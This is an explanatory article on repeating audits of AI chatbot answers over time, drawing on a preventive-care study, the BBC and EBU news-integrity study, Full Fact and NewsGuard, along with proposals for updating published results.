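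## Audits repeated on the same questions

Repeating an audit shows more than running it once, and is faster and cheaper than a trial with real patients. Suppose that a year later the urologists give the same 30 questions to a newer model, with the same prompt and the same two graders, and 28 replies earn a 4 or a 5 instead of 25. The new score is no better than the old one as a measure of advice on kidney stones in general, because the urologists still made up the questions. But the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than either score, because easy questions or generous graders raise both, so their effects largely cancel out, as they do when one study tests two models side by side.

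The comparison isn't always fair, though. Graders who like long replies will favour a newer model that writes longer ones. A score near 100% also leaves little room for an improvement to show.

The urologists can also compare the replies question by question:

| | New model: good reply | New model: poor reply |
|---|---|---|
| Old model: good reply | 24 | 1 |
| Old model: poor reply | 4 | 1 |

The overall gain is weak evidence that the newer model is better, because chance alone would split five changed replies at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The question that both models got wrong may be more useful, because the urologists can warn patients about it now and check it first when the next model comes out. The table also shows that the newer model got one question wrong that the older one got right, which the two totals alone would not reveal.

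### Preventive care, a year apart

In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) repeated an audit on the same questions. They took their reference answers from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades screening tests, preventive drugs and counselling for particular groups of people. They used all 142 recommendations on its website in May 2025, so they could not have favoured easy ones.

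Johnson and Gaissmaier used GPT-4o to turn each recommendation into a question from someone in the group it covers. For example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks whether he should have a scan for a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. They added to the questions that the person wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice and would make their own decision. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three from the first wave, for a total of 35 different models.

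Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded each reply twice on whether it matched the official recommendation. The main results cover only the replies on which its two verdicts agreed, about 95% in the first wave and 97% in the second. Kappa between the two rounds of grading was 0.89 and 0.94, but this measures only how consistently GPT-4.1 mini graded. No person graded the replies, so a mistake the model made both times would count as agreement.

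The share of replies that matched rose from 55.1% in 2025 to 67.7% in 2026, but the first wave included many small and old models, while the second had only two strong ones from each company. The three models tested in both waves together matched on 222 of 399 questions in 2025 (55.6%) and 228 of 411 in 2026 (55.5%), so the higher scores of the newer models probably didn't come from a change in the grading or the procedure.

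Comparing each company's best model in the two waves gives a clearer trend:

| Company | Best in 2025 | Matched | Best in 2026 | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 62.2% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 59.4% | GPT-5.5 | 81.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 66.9% | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 75.9% |
| NVIDIA | Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super v1 | 59.4% | Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super v1.5 | 69.1% |
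| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 57.6% | Llama 4 Maverick | 55.6% |

Meta had released nothing new, and its score hardly changed. If anything, the table understates the other companies' progress. Most of them had more models in the first wave than in the second, and the best of seven scores is more likely to be inflated by luck than the best of two.

### Why the prompt has to stay the same too

In 2026 Johnson and Gaissmaier also tried other prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score from 60.4% to 83.9%, higher than the much newer GPT-5.5 scored with the original prompt. If they had changed the prompt and the models at the same time, they couldn't have told how much of the gain came from each.

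The ranking of the two best models depended on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 87.8% to 81.3% with the original wording, but GPT-5.5 led by 87.8% to 80.6% when the sentences about hypothetical advice were removed. The abstract reports that the best model's score stayed at 87.77% after the removal, but the best model had changed. Both models beat all three older ones under every prompt Johnson and Gaissmaier tried. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that newer models follow the Task Force more closely, but not that Claude follows it most closely.

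### Errors that persisted

The Task Force gives each recommendation a letter, and the results by letter show which errors lasted:

| Grade | Meaning | Recommendations | Matched in 2025 | Matched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended, substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | Recommended, moderate or greater benefit | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | Offer to some patients, using judgement | 8 | 92% | 95% |
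| D | Recommended against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I | Not enough evidence to judge | 58 | 28% | 41% |

When these rates are weighted by the number of recommendations, grade I accounts for about two-thirds of all mismatches in 2025 and three-quarters in 2026. The newer models improved on every grade but were still worst at reproducing grade I, which means there is insufficient evidence. Models also got this grade wrong most often when Johnson and Gaissmaier asked them for a letter grade instead of advice. A team with time to test the next generation of models on only a few questions should start with grade I recommendations.

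The high score on grade C probably has little to do with knowledge. Grade C leaves the decision to the doctor and the patient, and the models tended to send people to their doctor whatever the question was. In a separate analysis, GPT-4.1 mini classed 98% of the 2025 replies as hedging or as telling the person to seek more information. In 2026 the figure was 85%, and it fell to 51% when the prompt no longer mentioned hypothetical advice. So the wording of the original prompt caused some of the hedging.

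In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave the right letter for 86% of the recommendations, but its advice matched them only 59% of the time. Its advice evidently didn't reflect all of its knowledge. Some of the improvement between the waves may therefore come from newer models stating the recommendations more plainly, rather than from greater medical knowledge. Either is an improvement for patients, but a doctor might prefer some of the hedging, and Johnson and Gaissmaier concede that sending people to a clinician can be right.

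### News answers from 22 broadcasters

Repeating a test is harder when the right answers change, as they do with news. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity questions about the news, and its journalists graded the replies. It then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the two published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

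This time 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They asked the assistants the same 30 questions, taken from real searches by their audiences, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters collected the replies between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists graded them without knowing which assistant had written each one. They graded 2,709 replies to the shared questions and 353 to questions on local stories.

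For each reply, the journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions that a reader would take for the broadcaster's. They could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, which meant problems that could materially mislead a reader. In all, 45% of replies had at least one significant issue. The figures for facts and context below come from the published counts, and the one for facts leaves out errors in quotations:

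| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Journalists found a significant issue in about three-quarters of Gemini's replies, by far the most of any chatbot, but Gemini had the fewest replies with a significant factual error. Its trouble was with sources, and it often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything. It also misquoted people more than the others did. Three-quarters is therefore far higher than the share of replies in which Gemini got the news wrong.

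The BBC's first round covered one broadcaster in one language, so its 51% isn't comparable with the 45%. A fair comparison uses only the BBC replies, 362 from the first round and 237 from the second. The share of these with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval for that drop would run from about 6 to 22 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a change that chance could easily produce.

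However, much else changed between the rounds. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably worked against an improvement. It also had to settle the second round's questions further ahead because so many broadcasters were involved. That set therefore had fewer developing stories, which the assistants handle badly, and this probably helped the scores. It is unclear how far the two effects cancel out. The 14-point difference is reasonable evidence that the BBC's journalists found fewer problems, but much weaker evidence that the assistants had improved by that much.

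Reusing the same questions would not have solved this. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the Pope, though he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. "Who is the Pope?" was a much easier question in March than in May. A repeated audit of news can keep the type of question and the grading rules the same, but not the difficulty of each question.

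The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The blind grading and the published counts reduce this concern, but all the graders were journalists from these organisations.

There seems to be no third round. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The time needed for grading is a likely reason. Journalists reported that checking a single reply could take several hours. Even at an average of one hour each, grading 3,062 replies would take one person nearly two years of full-time work. Johnson and Gaissmaier could include many more replies because a model graded them all, but as a result no human checked the grades.

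### How often to repeat

Two rounds a year apart can't show how much a chatbot's answers vary from day to day, and that variation could look like a trend. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the replies to 22 questions by hand on five criteria, including consistency over time. Many answers were reliable, but the models sometimes gave out-of-date information as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year, which should make it possible to separate daily variation from lasting change.

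Scores can also get worse over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. The EBU and BBC cite its finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. NewsGuard blamed this change for a rise in the share of replies that repeated false claims. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard reports only combined results because it regards the problem as industry-wide. The published trend is therefore of limited use to someone choosing a chatbot, since it can't show whether one chatbot got much worse or all of them got slightly worse.

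### Keeping a published result up to date

Few researchers can rerun a whole study whenever a new model comes out. Iacono makes three main proposals for handling claims that go out of date quickly, such as scores and rankings.

One option is to add a dated note when a journal accepts the paper, listing the relevant models released since the test and the conclusions they might affect. This takes almost no work. A paper on GPT-5.4 Mini accepted in late July 2026 could have mentioned that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and that the newer model might score higher. One dental study in Iacono's collection came out three days after acceptance, when the newest model it tested was about 287 days old. Iacono thought a note or a small retest was more realistic in that case than a full rerun.

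He also proposes that authors choose a small "sentinel subset" of questions in advance and put it to a newer model. It should contain the questions most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline cases, hard cases and dangerous failures. The original results stay as they were, and the new ones go into a dated supplement, even if they contradict the paper.

The third proposal is for authors to state what would prompt an update, such as a major new version of the model, the withdrawal of the tested version, a change in its tools or a fixed date. Iacono did this for his paper, which is due for review by 17 July 2027.

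Very few studies have yet repeated their tests on newer models. Three papers in Iacono's collection did, but changes to the test undermined the comparison in two of them. One, on guidelines for treating prolonged seizures, used a different number of repetitions for the old and new models. Another, on programming, changed the questions between versions. Iacono notes no such problem in the third, which ran successive GPT models on medical cases.

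### What can go wrong with a rerun

Rerunning only the questions that got poor replies can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose the urologists rerun five such questions and the new model answers four of them well. The old model might also do better on those five if they asked again, because a poor reply on a single run is sometimes due to chance. A subset made up of failures also can't show decline, so the urologists would miss any question that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The subset should therefore include some randomly chosen questions that the old model got right, and the urologists should rerun the old model too if they can.

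Even a well-chosen subset may be too small to show much. If a model matches about 80% of the Task Force's recommendations, its score on 20 randomly chosen questions could easily be 16 points higher or lower than its score on all 142. Twenty questions are therefore barely enough to detect the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5.

Publishing the questions can also make later audits misleading. Johnson and Gaissmaier put theirs online with the rest of their data, as good practice requires, so companies may train later models on them, and the resulting gain would look just like progress. Researchers can guard against this by adding newly worded questions in each wave. If a model does equally well on the old and new wordings, its score probably doesn't come from training on the published questions.

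Old models also become unavailable. The rule that Johnson and Gaissmaier used to pick models for the second wave implies that this happened to the best first-wave models from Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA within about a year. Models that anyone can download are safer for repeated tests. Meta's two Llama 4 models were in both waves, although Johnson and Gaissmaier had to reach them through a different service the second time. Researchers should also keep every reply so that, if GPT-4.1 mini is withdrawn too, a new grader could regrade the replies from 2025 and 2026 together and the two years could still be compared.

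As Iacono acknowledges, nobody has shown that a small subset of questions predicts the result of a full rerun. Johnson and Gaissmaier's data would allow a first test. Someone could draw thousands of 20-question subsets from their 142 questions, including some chosen by Iacono's criteria, and count how often results on the subset and the full set changed in the same direction between the waves.
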